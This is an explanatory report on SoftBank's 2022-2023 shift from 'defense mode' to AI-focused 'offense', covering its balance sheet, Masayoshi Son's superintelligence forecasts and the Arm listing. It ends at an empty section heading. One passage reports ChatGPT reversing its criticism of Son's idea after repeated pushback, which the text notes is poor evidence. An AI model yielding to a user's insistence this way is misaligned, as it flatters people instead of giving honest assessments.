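# SoftBank's 2023 shift from defense to offense and its turn to artificial intelligence

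## SoftBank on the defensive, May 2022 to spring 2023

SoftBank Group is a Japanese investment holding company with stakes in other businesses, mostly in technology and telecoms. Its annual profit depends largely on changes in the value of those stakes. Masayoshi Son founded the company in 1981 and still runs it. On June 21, 2023, amid excitement over advances in artificial intelligence (AI), Son told shareholders that the time had come to shift to "offence mode", Business Recorder reported. For the thirteen months before that, SoftBank had sold assets, built up cash and bought very little.

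SoftBank Group Corp., usually called SoftBank, is the listed parent company. Its Japanese telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., has had its own Tokyo listing since 2018 and manages its own borrowing.

### The funds and the yardsticks

SoftBank makes most of its technology investments through two Vision Funds. Vision Fund 1 reached its first close in May 2017 with over $93 billion committed, and SoftBank (2017) named Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, Apple, Foxconn, Qualcomm and Sharp as investors. Saudi Arabia had promised up to $45 billion and Mubadala $15 billion, according to Gulf Business' *Saudi/Abu Dhabi-backed SoftBank fund closes with $93bn of capital* (2017), so two Gulf states had committed almost two thirds of the money. Vision Fund 2, launched in 2019, failed to attract similar backers. SoftBank financed it with its own money and therefore bears its losses,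 whereas outside investors share the losses of Vision Fund 1.

Son has long told investors to pay less attention to net income than to net asset value (NAV) and the loan-to-value ratio (LTV). NAV is the value of SoftBank's holdings minus its adjusted net debt. LTV is that debt divided by the value of the holdings, so a lower number is safer. Company policy is to keep LTV below 25% in normal times and never let it exceed 35%, even in an emergency (SoftBank Group, 2023). SoftBank also wants its cash position, which includes the parent's cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit lines, to cover at least two years of bond redemptions.

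SoftBank's adjusted figures exclude the debts of businesses that finance themselves, among them SoftBank Corp., the Vision Funds and the chip designer Arm. They also exclude money SoftBank has raised against specific shares, and a matching amount is deducted from the value of its holdings. NAV is the company's own unaudited estimate, and the stock market has valued SoftBank at less. Son put NAV at ¥18.5 trillion at the end of March 2022, when the company's market value was ¥9.2 trillion.

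### What "defense mode" meant

Son declared defense mode on May 12, 2022, while presenting results for fiscal 2021, which ended on March 31, 2022. The Vision Funds had lost ¥3.5 trillion, according to CNN's *SoftBank reports record $27.5 billion loss on crashing tech stocks* (2022), and the group as a whole had lost ¥1.7 trillion, after a record profit the year before. Interest rates were rising, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Chinese regulators had cracked down on the country's technology companies. Shares in Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company and one of the funds' big holdings, had fallen almost 70% since January. Nussey's *SoftBank Vision Fund posts $26 billion loss; Son pledges defence* (2022) quotes Son as saying, "When the world is in disorder, SoftBank should play defence."

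According to the *Q4 2022 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2022), the policy combined stricter investment criteria with continued monetization, SoftBank's term for turning holdings into cash by selling them or raising money against them. When a reporter asked what would become stricter, Son described comparing an unlisted company's price with the valuations of listed competitors and doing more research into whether its business plan was believable. These are ordinary precautions, which raises the question of whether the funds had been taking them before. Son also had a reason to wait. Stock markets reprice companies every day, but the owners of private companies tend to hold out for the previous year's price, so the bargains would come later.

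Son said new investment might fall to half or a quarter of the previous year's level. KrASIA's *SoftBank's Son turns defensive in face of record USD 16 billion loss* reported that quarterly investment had already dropped from $20.9 billion to $2.5 billion within fiscal 2021. Son told the briefing that the stock market would recover in a year or two and that SoftBank could then go back on offense. The return to offense in mid-2023 fit that timetable, but in May 2022 Son had expected a recovery in share prices, not a technology, to prompt it.

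### The summer losses and Son's withdrawal

SoftBank Group's *Earnings Results for Q1 FY2022* (2022) recorded a net loss of ¥3,162.7 billion for the next quarter, April to June 2022, the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. *‘I am quite embarrassed and remorseful’* (Daniel, 2022) quoted Son as saying that big profits had made him "somewhat delirious" and that he was now "quite embarrassed and remorseful". SoftBank had approved only $600 million of Vision Fund investments in the quarter, 97% less than a year earlier. Son announced cost cuts "with no sacred cows" and said he had to cut a significant number of the Vision Fund's staff. He admitted to an urge to buy while prices were low, but thought that a mistake then could do irreversible damage.

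The two Vision Funds put $2.5 billion into companies between April and September 2022, only about $300 million of it after June, according to SoftBank Group's *Earnings Results for Q2 FY2022* (2022). The funds therefore paid out about $2.2 billion from April to June, when SoftBank approved $600 million in investments. The difference presumably went to earlier commitments. The $300 million for July to September was 97% below the year before, which is why press reports cite the same percentage for two different quarters.

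At the results briefing of November 11, 2022, Son spoke for about 25 minutes on his plans for Arm, which SoftBank had bought in 2016 and had recently failed to sell to Nvidia. He then handed over to the chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto. Son remained chief executive but delegated earnings briefings and daily management to devote himself to "Arm's next phase of explosive growth", a phrase quoted in UKTN's *Masayoshi Son to devote himself to ‘explosive growth’ of Arm* (2022). From then on, investors would hear from him only at the annual shareholders' meeting in June. Gearoid Reidy, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times (2022), took the speech as the end of an era and guessed that SoftBank's next incarnation might be "simply a little boring".

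Son withdrew even though SoftBank had just had a very profitable quarter. The company made a profit of about ¥3 trillion from July to September, nearly all of it from Alibaba, which reduced its loss for the half-year to ¥129.1 billion.

### How Alibaba paid for the retreat

SoftBank had put ¥7.4 billion into the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba since 2000, and by 2022 the stake was the obvious asset to turn into cash. SoftBank raised the cash chiefly through prepaid forward contracts, under which it received money at once and settled a year or two later by delivering shares or paying cash. In August and September 2022 it settled a large batch of these contracts early by handing over shares. Its voting stake dropped below 20%, so Alibaba no longer counted as an associate, the accounting term for a company over which a shareholder has significant influence. SoftBank then had to revalue the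 shares it still held, and booked a gain of ¥3,996.7 billion.

That gain brought in no cash. SoftBank Group's *Earnings Results for FY2022* (2023) shows that Alibaba added ¥4,340.3 billion to pre-tax income in fiscal 2022, more than nine tenths of it from the revaluation. SoftBank's disposals of Alibaba shares triggered the gain, but most of it was on shares that SoftBank still held, so the common account that SoftBank cushioned its losses by selling Alibaba shares is only half right. The cash came from new forward contracts, which raised $35.46 billion during the year.

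By May 2023 SoftBank had committed almost all its remaining Alibaba shares to contracts of this kind, so it had few left with which to raise more money. Goto put the total return on the Alibaba investment at ¥9.7 trillion over 23 years.

### The balance sheet at March 31, 2023

*Message from Our CFO* (Goto, 2023) is the source for most of the year's figures. Net debt for March 2022 is calculated from the ¥3.0 trillion fall that Goto reported.

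| | March 31, 2022 | March 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| NAV | ¥18.5 trillion | ¥14.1 trillion |
| Net debt | ¥4.7 trillion | ¥1.7 trillion |
| LTV | 20.4% | 11.0% |
| Cash position | ¥2.9 trillion | ¥5.1 trillion |
| Stake in Alibaba | 24.4% | 13.7% |
| Vision Fund investment in the year to that date | $44.3 billion | $3.1 billion |

Investment fell by 93%, to about a fourteenth of the previous year's level, whereas Son had spoken of a half or a quarter.

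SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. Holdings equal NAV plus net debt, so ¥14.1 trillion + ¥1.7 trillion = ¥15.8 trillion. Dividing ¥1.7 trillion by ¥15.8 trillion gives 10.8%, and rounding accounts for the small gap to the reported 11.0% (SoftBank reports holdings of ¥15.9 trillion). The ratio improved even though NAV fell, because net debt shrank by almost two thirds while holdings shrank by about one third.

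This was a very cautious position by SoftBank's own limits. With debt unchanged, the holdings would have had to lose 57% of their value before LTV reached 25%, and 69% before it reached 35%. The position also left room for offense, since SoftBank could have borrowed about ¥3 trillion more and spent it all on new holdings before LTV reached 25%.

Amir Anvarzadeh, a strategist at Asymmetric Advisors, thought SoftBank's valuations were still catching up with the market. In a note quoted by Business Standard, he wrote that its unlisted companies, around 60% of its investments, had not been marked down by more than 20%. If he was right, the NAV of ¥14.1 trillion was too high. But even a drastic markdown would have left LTV under the limit, so the valuations mattered much less to the safety of the balance sheet.

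SoftBank raised about ¥5.7 trillion by monetizing assets. It used ¥2.4 trillion to repay debt and ¥1.1 trillion to buy back its own shares, and put only ¥0.4 trillion into the Vision Funds. Goto acknowledged that conventional prudence would have meant restraint on buybacks too. Roughly ¥0.5 trillion of the rise in the cash position was unused credit rather than cash.

### Which loss?

Press reports from this period give loss figures for SoftBank that differ by a factor of five. Many of these figures are correct, but they differ because they cover different periods and because some refer to the funds and others to the whole group.

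| Period | Whose loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | Vision Funds | about ¥3.5 trillion |
| Fiscal 2021 | Whole group, net | ¥1.7 trillion |
| April to June 2022 | Whole group, net | ¥3.16 trillion (about $23 billion) |
| Fiscal 2022 | Vision Funds | ¥5.32 trillion |
| Fiscal 2022 | Whole group, net | ¥970.1 billion |
| 2017 to March 2023 | Vision Funds, cumulative | $8.5 billion |

The most common mistake is to attribute the whole group's loss to its funds. City AM's *SoftBank boss ‘ashamed’ as Vision Fund suffers $23.1bn loss*, for example, presents the group's loss for one quarter as the Vision Fund's.

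In fiscal 2022 the group lost less than a fifth as much as the funds, mainly because gains of ¥4,560.5 billion at the parent, nearly all from Alibaba, offset most of the funds' loss, and outside investors in the Vision Funds bore another ¥1,127.9 billion. Currency losses, interest and tax brought the group's result down to a net loss of ¥970.1 billion.

The cumulative loss is small compared with the annual losses because gains from earlier years partly offset two terrible ones. The funds also performed very differently. At the end of March 2023, Vision Fund 1 still had a cumulative gain of $11.4 billion on its investments. Vision Fund 2, which SoftBank had financed itself, had a cumulative loss of $18.3 billion, and the smaller Latin American funds had lost $1.7 billion.

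### Goto softens the line

In February 2023, at the first results briefing without Son, Goto said repeatedly that SoftBank would stay in defensive mode, according to Bloomberg Línea's *SoftBank Loses $5.9 Billion In Q4 2022 as Son Skips Earnings Call*. On May 11, one of his slides summed up the past year as "Total Defense", but he asked whether SoftBank should remain in defense or balance it with offense, as Alpha Spread's *Earnings Call Transcript* records. Market conditions offered little reason to change, since the geopolitical risks all remained, but on a call with investors that day Goto named the rapid rise of generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text and images, as a main reason to resume investing, according to SoftBank Group's *FY22Q4 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2023).

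Goto promised that SoftBank would not return to its investment pace of two or three years earlier. Navneet Govil, the Vision Funds' finance chief, said on the same call that they "continue to be in the defensive mode" and had close to $5 billion available for Vision Fund 2 to invest. Press reports gave opposite impressions of Goto's position. Quartz reported his remark that SoftBank wanted to take steps "one by one", while Asia Business Daily's *SoftBank Vision Fund 52 Trillion KRW Worst Loss...* quoted him as saying that it was difficult to resume investing for the time being. Both reports were consistent with his presentation, in which he cited the markets as a reason for caution and the technology as a reason to move ahead.

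One analyst on the call doubted that new investments made sense. The analyst argued that SoftBank's shares traded so far below NAV that buying them back offered close to 100% upside, in assets that the company already knew and that were heavily exposed to AI. Goto replied that buybacks add nothing to the company's value and that an investment company has to invest. His reply concerned SoftBank's purpose and did not address the comparison of returns.

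Another caller asked whether the shareholders' meeting on June 21 would bring clarity about the surplus cash. Goto said he did not know what Son would talk about: "Nobody can stop him, so he will speak as he wants."

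## What Son announced, June to October 2023

Son made the case for offense five times between June 20 and October 4, 2023. He spoke to the shareholders of two companies, a university symposium and business customers, and he wrote in SoftBank's annual report. He made many forecasts but described few plans, and he did not name a sum to invest or a company to buy in any of the published accounts.

### The two shareholders' meetings

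On June 20 Son spoke at the meeting of SoftBank Corp., the telecoms subsidiary. It was his first public appearance in seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Son Says Losing AI Bets Will Drive SoftBank to Win Big* (2023). He told shareholders that a huge revolution was coming and that the parent company's job was to invest in it early and aggressively. He said a few short-term losses would not deter SoftBank: "We will rule the world in the end." *‘I am chatting with ChatGPT every day’* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Son also admitted to many mistakes in his AI investments, some of them embarrassing, and claimed to speak almost daily with Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

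The subsidiary's plans were more modest and more definite than Son's. Junichi Miyakawa, its chief executive, presented a record profit target of ¥535 billion for fiscal 2025 and described work with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to equip the subsidiary's data centers. SoftBank Corp.'s (2023) account of the meeting does not mention Son's speech.

SoftBank's own shareholders met the next morning. Nussey and Bridge (2023), in *SoftBank to shift to 'offence mode' as AI booms*, quoted Son's widely reported line, "The time has come to shift to offence mode." In the company's Japanese transcript, SoftBank Group's *第43回定時株主総会* (2023), Son uses the phrase *hanten kōsei*, a military term for a counteroffensive. He announced the counteroffensive at the end of his presentation, but before and after that he said only that the time for it was approaching. The turn therefore sounded slightly less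 complete in Japanese than in English.

One shareholder asked whether ¥5 trillion was enough to carry out even one of Son's ideas. Son replied that it was enough for several, which SoftBank would realize step by step, with the chip designer Arm as the key. Another asked what SoftBank would do over the coming year to make AI profitable, and Son said he would keep immersing himself in the AI revolution. He declined to discuss the timing or size of share buybacks. The only formal decision with much bearing on AI was the election of Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, to SoftBank's board. SoftBank's shares still closed 3.7% higher that day.

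### Eight months with ChatGPT

Son explained his long absence by describing a personal crisis and recovery. Around October 2022, he said, he had asked himself how many years he had left as an entrepreneur, found his career empty and wept for days. He decided that he had always wanted to be an "architect" of humanity's future. He then went back to inventing, which he had last done seriously as a 19-year-old student, and by June 2023 he counted 630 inventions. Staff worked in three shifts so that someone could act within five minutes whenever he photographed a page of his notebook, and five patent firms prepared the applications.

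The 630 were ideas for patents, not working products, and Son expected most of them to be duds. At the June 2024 shareholders' meeting, he put the total at 1,008 patent applications by the end of 2023, according to SoftBank Group's transcript. A shareholder who had looked at the roughly 150 already published thought they mainly concerned self-driving cars and factory robots.

Son used ChatGPT to debate his ideas. In one session at about four in the morning, he said, the chatbot called an idea of his unrealistic because it would need an enormous amount of computing power. He argued back, it raised further problems, and after more than ten rounds it called the idea feasible and wonderful. *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears* (Shin, 2023) gives the number of rounds as "several dozen", but the Japanese word means between ten and twenty. Son told the story as a victory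 over GPT, but it is poor evidence for the idea, since a chatbot may give way to a user who keeps insisting.

### From calculation to superintelligence

Son began his argument for the shift with a short history of computing. The first computers calculated. Later ones stored the world's information, and Yahoo and Google made it searchable. Son argued that OpenAI had now turned the computer into a machine that reasons, and that machines that create would come next. He had asked ChatGPT to continue the final episode of the manga *Astro Boy*, and it had immediately written one new story after another.

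His main evidence was exam results. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, could not have passed a university entrance exam. GPT-4, released in March 2023, passed the American bar exam with a score in the top 10% and got 87% on a medical licensing exam. Son expected AI to come first in every subject within a few years. He answered the objection that a machine cannot become cleverer than its programmers by saying that nobody programs GPT's answers, because it learns from data.

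He went on to predict that AI would overtake human intelligence within ten years, an event he called the "Singularity", and that within decades it would reach at least 10,000 times the combined wisdom of all humanity. He expected a trillion Arm-based chips, many of them in sensors such as thermometers and traffic lights, to supply it with data. Robots would design and build other robots and provide food, clothing and housing for almost nothing.

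Son said he had calculated the factor of 10,000 from Arm's plans for future chips. This is the weakest step in his argument, because chip plans can support a forecast of how much computing a device will do, but intelligence has no agreed unit and nobody knows how to add up the wisdom of eight billion people. Son largely conceded this in 2024, when he told shareholders that he had chosen the number himself and that 100 would serve as well, since people would be outmatched in either case.

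Son's forecast could be right without SoftBank profiting from it. His case that it would profit rested on the company's cash, its nearly 500 portfolio companies and, above all, Arm. He showed a chart of Arm-based chip shipments, which had risen every year and totaled 258 billion. He predicted that devices of every kind would combine Arm's processors with graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The shipments were good evidence of Arm's reach, especially in smartphones, where Son called it overwhelmingly the world leader, but not of how much it would earn from AI.

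### July: a symposium and a letter

On July 4 Son joined a panel at the University of Tokyo, during a symposium on generative AI that the engineering school held with a law firm. The University of Tokyo's *東大×生成AIシンポジウム 生成AIが切り拓く未来と日本の展望* (2023) lists the other panelists as the industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, Shane Gu of OpenAI and Yutaka Matsuo, a professor who chaired the government's AI strategy council and also sat on SoftBank's board. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave an address. The audience could influence policy, and Son urged Japan on but made no announcements.

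He compared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people in almost all areas, to a crystal ball that could answer any question accurately. He also advised Japan not to get distracted by saving electricity, because it would one day have unlimited clean energy. Both remarks come from Benzinga's *Masayoshi Son Sees AI Surpassing Human Intelect And Infiltrating Every Industry*, a machine-written summary of a Wall Street Journal report, so the exact wording is uncertain. Three months later, however, Miyakawa warned customers that by 2030 Japan's data processing would need the output of 580 large thermal power plants, which the country could not afford to build.

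The annual report appeared at the end of July. *Going on the Offensive to Lead the Information Revolution* (Son, 2023) repeated most of the June speech for investors, but this time Son announced the shift unambiguously: "the time has come for our Group to go on the offensive." He called fiscal 2023 critical and cited the cash position and low LTV as proof that SoftBank was ready. He also wrote that he was enjoying the work too much to hand over to a successor.

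Goto, the chief financial officer, was more restrained. In the same report, he kept to the balance between defense and offense that he had raised in May. In a video at the June meeting, SoftBank had similarly promised to keep its financial limits, watch the markets and stay flexible enough for both defense and offense. Son and Goto could both be right, since Son was describing the company's direction and Goto the limits on its pace. But their attitudes to money differed sharply. Son told shareholders in June that gains and losses of ¥2 trillion or ¥3 trillion were within the margin of error, though he added that he shouldn't say so.

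### SoftBank World and the forecasts

On October 4 Son addressed SoftBank World, the telecoms subsidiary's largest event for business customers. He had a commercial reason to promote AI to this audience. Many Japanese companies had banned ChatGPT for fear of data leaks, and Nordot quoted him as calling this their biggest problem. "AI is not our enemy," he said. *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he asked the audience whether they wanted to be goldfish.

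The forecasts had become more specific since June:

| Statement in 2023 | AI overtakes people | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| June 21, shareholders' meeting | "Singularity" within ten years, when AI overtakes human intelligence | At least 10,000 times the sum of human wisdom, within some decades |
| July, annual report | "Singularity" within the next decade, when AI surpasses humans' "collective intelligence" | At least 10,000 times the sum of human intelligence, "a few decades away" |
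| October 4, SoftBank World | AGI within ten years, at ten times the sum of human intelligence | "Artificial Super Intelligence" in 20 years, at 10,000 times human intelligence |

Press accounts of the October speech differ on one date. Reuters reported that Son expected AGI within ten years, and AP quoted him as saying that it would surpass humanity's total intelligence tenfold "in 10 years", but Taylor gave 2030 for the same tenfold lead. The company's records support the ten-year figure. SoftBank Corp.'s *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI* (2023) mentions a keynote forecast at the event that AGI would affect every industry within ten years, and Son told shareholders in June 2024 that his public forecast for AGI had been about ten years. The 2030 date may have been a passing remark or a reporter's mistake.

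Reuters also wrote that Son was giving a timeline for AGI for the first time, but he had given one in June and another in July, when he called it the Singularity. Son said he thought nobody else believed that AGI would come within a decade. But in another keynote at the conference that day, Miyakawa said that the Singularity might arrive in 2025, though he seems to have meant a hardware milestone on the way to AGI (SoftBank Corp., 2023).

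At the June 2024 meeting Son brought both dates forward and lowered his thresholds. He said AGI would arrive in three to five years, but at only one to ten times human ability, which he thought too little to change how people live. Superintelligence would follow in about ten years and be 10,000 times cleverer than any genius, whereas in 2023 he had compared it with all of humanity combined. He now called superintelligence SoftBank's mission and said he had settled on it on June 11, 2023, ten days before the "offense mode" speech, without telling the public. Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024) quotes him calling everything the company had done until then "a warm up". In June 2025 he kept the factor of 10,000 and added the goal of becoming the world's leading superintelligence platform provider within ten years, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group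 (9984) AGM 2025 summary* (2026). In June 2026 he again expected superintelligence in the next decade, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), which put it about two years later than his 2024 forecast. Asked at that meeting about an AI bubble, he called the idea an insult to AI, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’* (2026).

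### Danger and rules

At the June 21 meeting, a shareholder asked about calls from Elon Musk and others to halt AI development. Son replied that superintelligence in the wrong hands could have results more frightening than the atomic bomb, and that rules against misuse were necessary. He compared them to traffic laws, such as speed limits and red lights, which keep driving reasonably safe. But he said the societies that adopted cars fastest became richer, so it would be wrong to hold AI back out of fear. The July letter argued more soberly that unconstrained AI "could have devastating consequences" if people abused it, but that over-regulation would be unfortunate.

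Another shareholder brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines make war on people. Son accepted that the risk existed and thought that rules and precautions, adopted early enough, could keep AI safe. He added that every society has a few malicious people, who can use an AI that is only a tool as easily as anyone else can. He therefore wanted engineers to give AI *risei*, reason in the sense of self-restraint, so that it could regulate itself. He said that a fair number of his own inventions concerned an "emotion engine" for this purpose, and that he had been filing such patents since SoftBank developed its robot Pepper about ten years earlier.

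The English version of the letter obscures this idea. It recommends giving AI "the capability of reasoning", by which Son presumably also meant *risei*, since he credits GPT-4 with reasoning a few paragraphs earlier.

Self-restraint might help against misuse, but it does little to solve the *Terminator* problem. An AI that can refuse a malicious user can also refuse a well-meaning one, and people would have to trust its judgment. Son said he believed this was achievable but did not explain how anyone would check.

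SoftBank made no safety commitment with these remarks. The June transcript, the July letter and press reports of the October speech mention neither money for safety research nor safety conditions for the companies it funds. In a company video at the 2024 meeting, SoftBank ranked "responsible AI" as its most important sustainability issue and said it aimed to establish AI governance across the group, but gave no budget.

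### "Playing catch-up"

In early July, two weeks after the June speech, the Wall Street Journal criticized Son's record on AI in *He Spent $140 Billion on AI With Little to Show* (Brown, 2023). Son had been promising an AI strategy for years, telling investors in 2018 that SoftBank was focusing on "one theme, which is AI", and in 2020 that it would be the investment company for the AI revolution. Brown wrote that SoftBank had since put more than $140 billion into over 400 startups, but had missed the boom in generative AI and was "playing catch-up". Son had mentioned AI more than 500 times in public since 2017, according to *Son Jeong-ui Emphasizes AI 500 Times but Overlooked in the 'ChatGPT Craze'*, The Asia Business Daily's summary of the Journal's report.

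On June 21, a shareholder asked why the Vision Funds held companies that had little to do with AI. Son said he looked for businesses built on AI or the best applications for an AI age, but would also consider an interesting application that might use AI later. Almost any promising internet company could meet those criteria, including many that would never develop AI themselves.

Nvidia is the most painful example, because SoftBank had owned a large stake in it. SoftBank sold the whole stake, worth $3.6 billion, in 2019. It bought shares again in 2020 and sold them all in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Son said at the 2024 meeting that he had wanted to buy all of Nvidia in 2016, the month after he bought Arm, and had spent four hours in his garden in California trying to persuade its chief executive, Jensen Huang. By Son's account, SoftBank later bought about 5%, and colleagues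 urged him to take the profit. He agreed because a stake of that size seemed to have little strategic value.

He also said that he had been ready to invest ¥1 trillion in OpenAI, but that Altman chose Microsoft's money instead. SoftBank's shareholders missed most of the gains, but if Son remembered these talks correctly, he recognized both companies early, and it is unfair to say that he overlooked generative AI.

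Son had already answered the Journal's general criticism in June. He regretted some investments and took all the blame for WeWork, the office-sharing company, which he called a stain on his life. But he argued that venture investing does not need many winners. Nussey and Bridge quoted him as saying that one or two smash hits in a hundred would "pay back everything". He believed he had already found more than that. Later in the meeting, he said that five or six of the 500 companies might be huge successes, and that another 50 to 100 might grow five- or tenfold, enough by themselves to recover the whole outlay.

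The second claim holds in most versions. If all the investments were the same size and every other company became worthless, 50 companies growing tenfold or 100 growing fivefold would recover exactly the money invested, but 50 growing fivefold would recover only half. The actual position was better than this assumes, because by March 2023 the two Vision Funds were down only about 5% on the $139.8 billion they had invested.

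Relying on one or two hits is much harder with funds of this size. Spread over 500 companies, $139.8 billion comes to about $280 million each, so one average investment would have to grow 500-fold to repay the total. Alibaba returned about 1,300 times what SoftBank put in, but that investment was far smaller and took more than two decades.

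## The Arm listing and what it made possible

When Son called Arm "the key" in June 2023, SoftBank still owned the company only because an attempt to sell it had failed. Three months later, Arm's shares began trading on Nasdaq. Over the same few weeks, SoftBank promised to pay about three times as much for Arm shares as the listing raised, so the cash alone does not explain how the listing funded the offensive.

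### Arm's business and its years under SoftBank

Arm, based in Cambridge, England, designs central processing units (CPUs), the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. In 2023 it left manufacturing to others. Chip companies pay a license fee for access to a design and then a royalty on each chip they ship, usually a share of the chip's selling price. Haas (2023), in *Message from Arm CEO*, wrote that a new license yields no royalties for at least two to three years, though a successful design may then earn them for decades. According to Arm's listing prospectus, 46% of its royalty revenue in fiscal 2022 came from products released between 1990 and 2012.

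More than 99% of smartphones contained Arm processors, but royalties came to only about 1.7% of the value of the chips that used its technology. Revenue in fiscal 2022 was flat at $2.68 billion, and profit from continuing operations was $524 million. The prospectus correctly described the CPU as vital to every AI system, whether it works alone or with a graphics processor. But Arm's dominance was in phones, and the AI boom had yet to show up in its sales.

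SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for about $32 billion. Arm announced the price as £17 a share, 43% above the market price. Reuters' *SoftBank Agrees to Buy Major Chip Firm for $32 Billion* (2016) called the purchase a bet on the mobile internet. A year later SoftBank arranged to put 24.99% of Arm into Vision Fund 1. SoftBank Group's *SoftBank Vision Fund's First Major Closing* valued those shares at about $8.2 billion and counted them toward the $28 billion SoftBank had promised the fund.

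In 2020, SoftBank set out to monetize ¥4.5 trillion of assets and agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion in cash and Nvidia shares. The proposed sale angered Arm's customers, who did not want a single chip company to own technology they all relied on, Fortune (2023) reported. Regulators also objected, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022. By then it was worth up to $80 billion, according to Reuters' *SoftBank mulls $8 billion margin loan as part of Arm IPO*. SoftBank turned to a listing instead.

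SoftBank's chief financial officer later defended the attempt to sell Arm to Nvidia but was glad it had failed. In *CFO Message*, Goto (2024) conceded that SoftBank's net asset value would have been higher if the sale had gone through, because Nvidia's share price had risen, but he thought Arm might well prove worth more over 20 years.

### The purchase and the sale

In August 2023 a SoftBank subsidiary bought all but one of Vision Fund 1's Arm shares for about $16.1 billion, leaving SoftBank with virtually all of Arm. According to the prospectus, the price was based on an earlier contract between SoftBank and the fund, and SoftBank would pay it in installments over two years.

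SoftBank then sold a tenth of Arm to the public as American depositary shares, certificates that trade in the United States and each represent one ordinary share. It sold 95.5 million at first and another 7 million when the underwriters, the banks handling the sale, used their option to buy more. At $51 each, the 102.5 million shares sold for $5,227.5 million. The underwriters kept $1.02 a share, which left $5,123 million, the sum in SoftBank Group's *Closing of Arm’s Initial Public Offering and Full Exercise of Underwriters’ Option* (2023). All of it went to SoftBank because Arm issued no new shares in the offering.

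| | Purchase from Vision Fund 1 | Sale in the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2023 | September 2023 |
| Shares | about 256.2 million (24.99%) | 102.5 million (10%) |
| Price per share | about $62.84 | $51.00 |
| Total | about $16.1 billion | $5.12 billion after fees |
| Value of all Arm's shares at that price | $64.4 billion | $52.3 billion |
| Payment | installments over two years | on closing |

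SoftBank raised its stake in Arm from 75% to 100%, and the listing then reduced it to 90%. It had committed 3.1 times what the listing raised to buy the remaining 25%, at a price per share 23% above what the public paid. Many accounts put the premium at 18% because they compare $64.4 billion with a market value of about $54.5 billion that includes shares promised to employees. The $64.4 billion covered only existing shares, so 23% is the fairer comparison.

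Arm had earlier hoped to raise $8 billion to $10 billion from the listing. Fortune reported that the target came down at least partly because SoftBank decided to buy the fund's stake. Nvidia and nine other technology companies, most of them Arm's customers or suppliers, said they might buy up to $735 million of the shares between them.

### Did SoftBank overpay its own fund?

At the offer price, the fund's shares would have cost about $13.1 billion. SoftBank agreed to pay $3 billion more. It managed the fund, and Saudi and Abu Dhabi state investors held large interests in it, so critics could reasonably ask whether SoftBank's shareholders were subsidizing those investors. SoftBank had also invested in the fund, so some of the payment would return to it, but much of the benefit went to outsiders.

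SoftBank also had a motive to please the first Vision Fund's outside investors. techpartner.news' *SoftBank in talks to buy Vision Fund's quarter stake in Arm* noted that the fund's losses had kept outside investors away from Vision Fund 2, and that a windfall might persuade them to invest with SoftBank again. The fund could instead have sold its Arm shares on the market over one or two years, but the price might have fallen in that time. SoftBank took on that risk by buying the stake, and paid a premium to do so.

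In the 2024 report, Goto acknowledged that some stakeholders had questioned the price, which he put at about ¥2.3 trillion, roughly 20% above the offer price. He answered that "we believe in Arm's future growth potential more than anyone", that the shares had risen since, and that the former skeptics were presumably pleased. By May 2024, Arm's market value was $113 billion, and the shares bought from the fund were worth about $28 billion, $12 billion more than SoftBank had agreed to pay.

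The gain shows that SoftBank was right to want the shares, but not that it had to pay $62.84 for them, since it would have gained $3 billion more at $51. The earlier contract is a better defense of the price. If it bound SoftBank to a price formula, the company had little choice in August 2023, though its reason for agreeing to the formula would still need explaining. Goto's reply does not mention the contract. Paying in installments also lowered the effective price somewhat, unless SoftBank owed interest on the unpaid part.

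### Gains that bypassed the profit figure

SoftBank gained ¥674.4 billion ($4.65 billion) on the Arm shares it sold to the public but did not report the gain as profit. Because Arm remained a subsidiary, accounting rules treated the sale of a minority stake as a transaction between owners. SoftBank therefore added the gain directly to its capital surplus, a part of shareholders' equity, as SoftBank Group's *Earnings Results for Q2 FY2023* (2023) explained. It reported a net loss of ¥1,408.7 billion for the half-year that included the listing.

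The later rise in Arm's share price did not count as profit either, because a parent company's accounts include a subsidiary's earnings, not changes in its market value. In fiscal 2023 SoftBank booked a loss of ¥33 billion from Arm because of higher spending on staff and share awards, according to BusinessLIVE's *Technology investor SoftBank hits second consecutive quarterly profit* (2024).

Before the purchase, the Vision Funds' results included changes in Arm's value, because Vision Fund 1 treated its 25% stake as an investment and regularly revalued it. In April to June 2023 the funds reported a gain of ¥159.8 billion, their first in six quarters. SoftBank Group's *Earnings Results for Q1 FY2023* (2023) also reported a loss of ¥13.0 billion when SoftBank's own subsidiaries, mainly Arm, were excluded. SoftBank removed the ¥172.8 billion difference when it combined the group's accounts.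 Mobile World Live reported both the gain and the loss. Without Arm, Vision Fund 1 lost ¥38.7 billion in the quarter, although the techpartner.news article credited the fund's recovery to AI startups.

The same problem affects the funds' record on sales. Their managers wrote in the annual report (SoftBank Group, 2024) that they had monetized more than $22 billion of investments in fiscal 2023. That sum included the unpaid installments for Arm, so nearly three quarters of it was money SoftBank owed.

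### Cash

The cash from the listing was useful to SoftBank but not essential. The $5.12 billion equaled about 15% of SoftBank's cash position in March 2023. Prepaid forward contracts on Alibaba shares brought in almost as much, $4.39 billion, between April and June. According to Goto, SoftBank invested nearly $4 billion during fiscal 2023. It could have paid for those investments many times over without listing Arm.

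Together, the August and September transactions also used up cash, because SoftBank owed the fund about $11 billion more than it received from the public. Paying in installments postponed most of the cost.

### Loans against Arm shares

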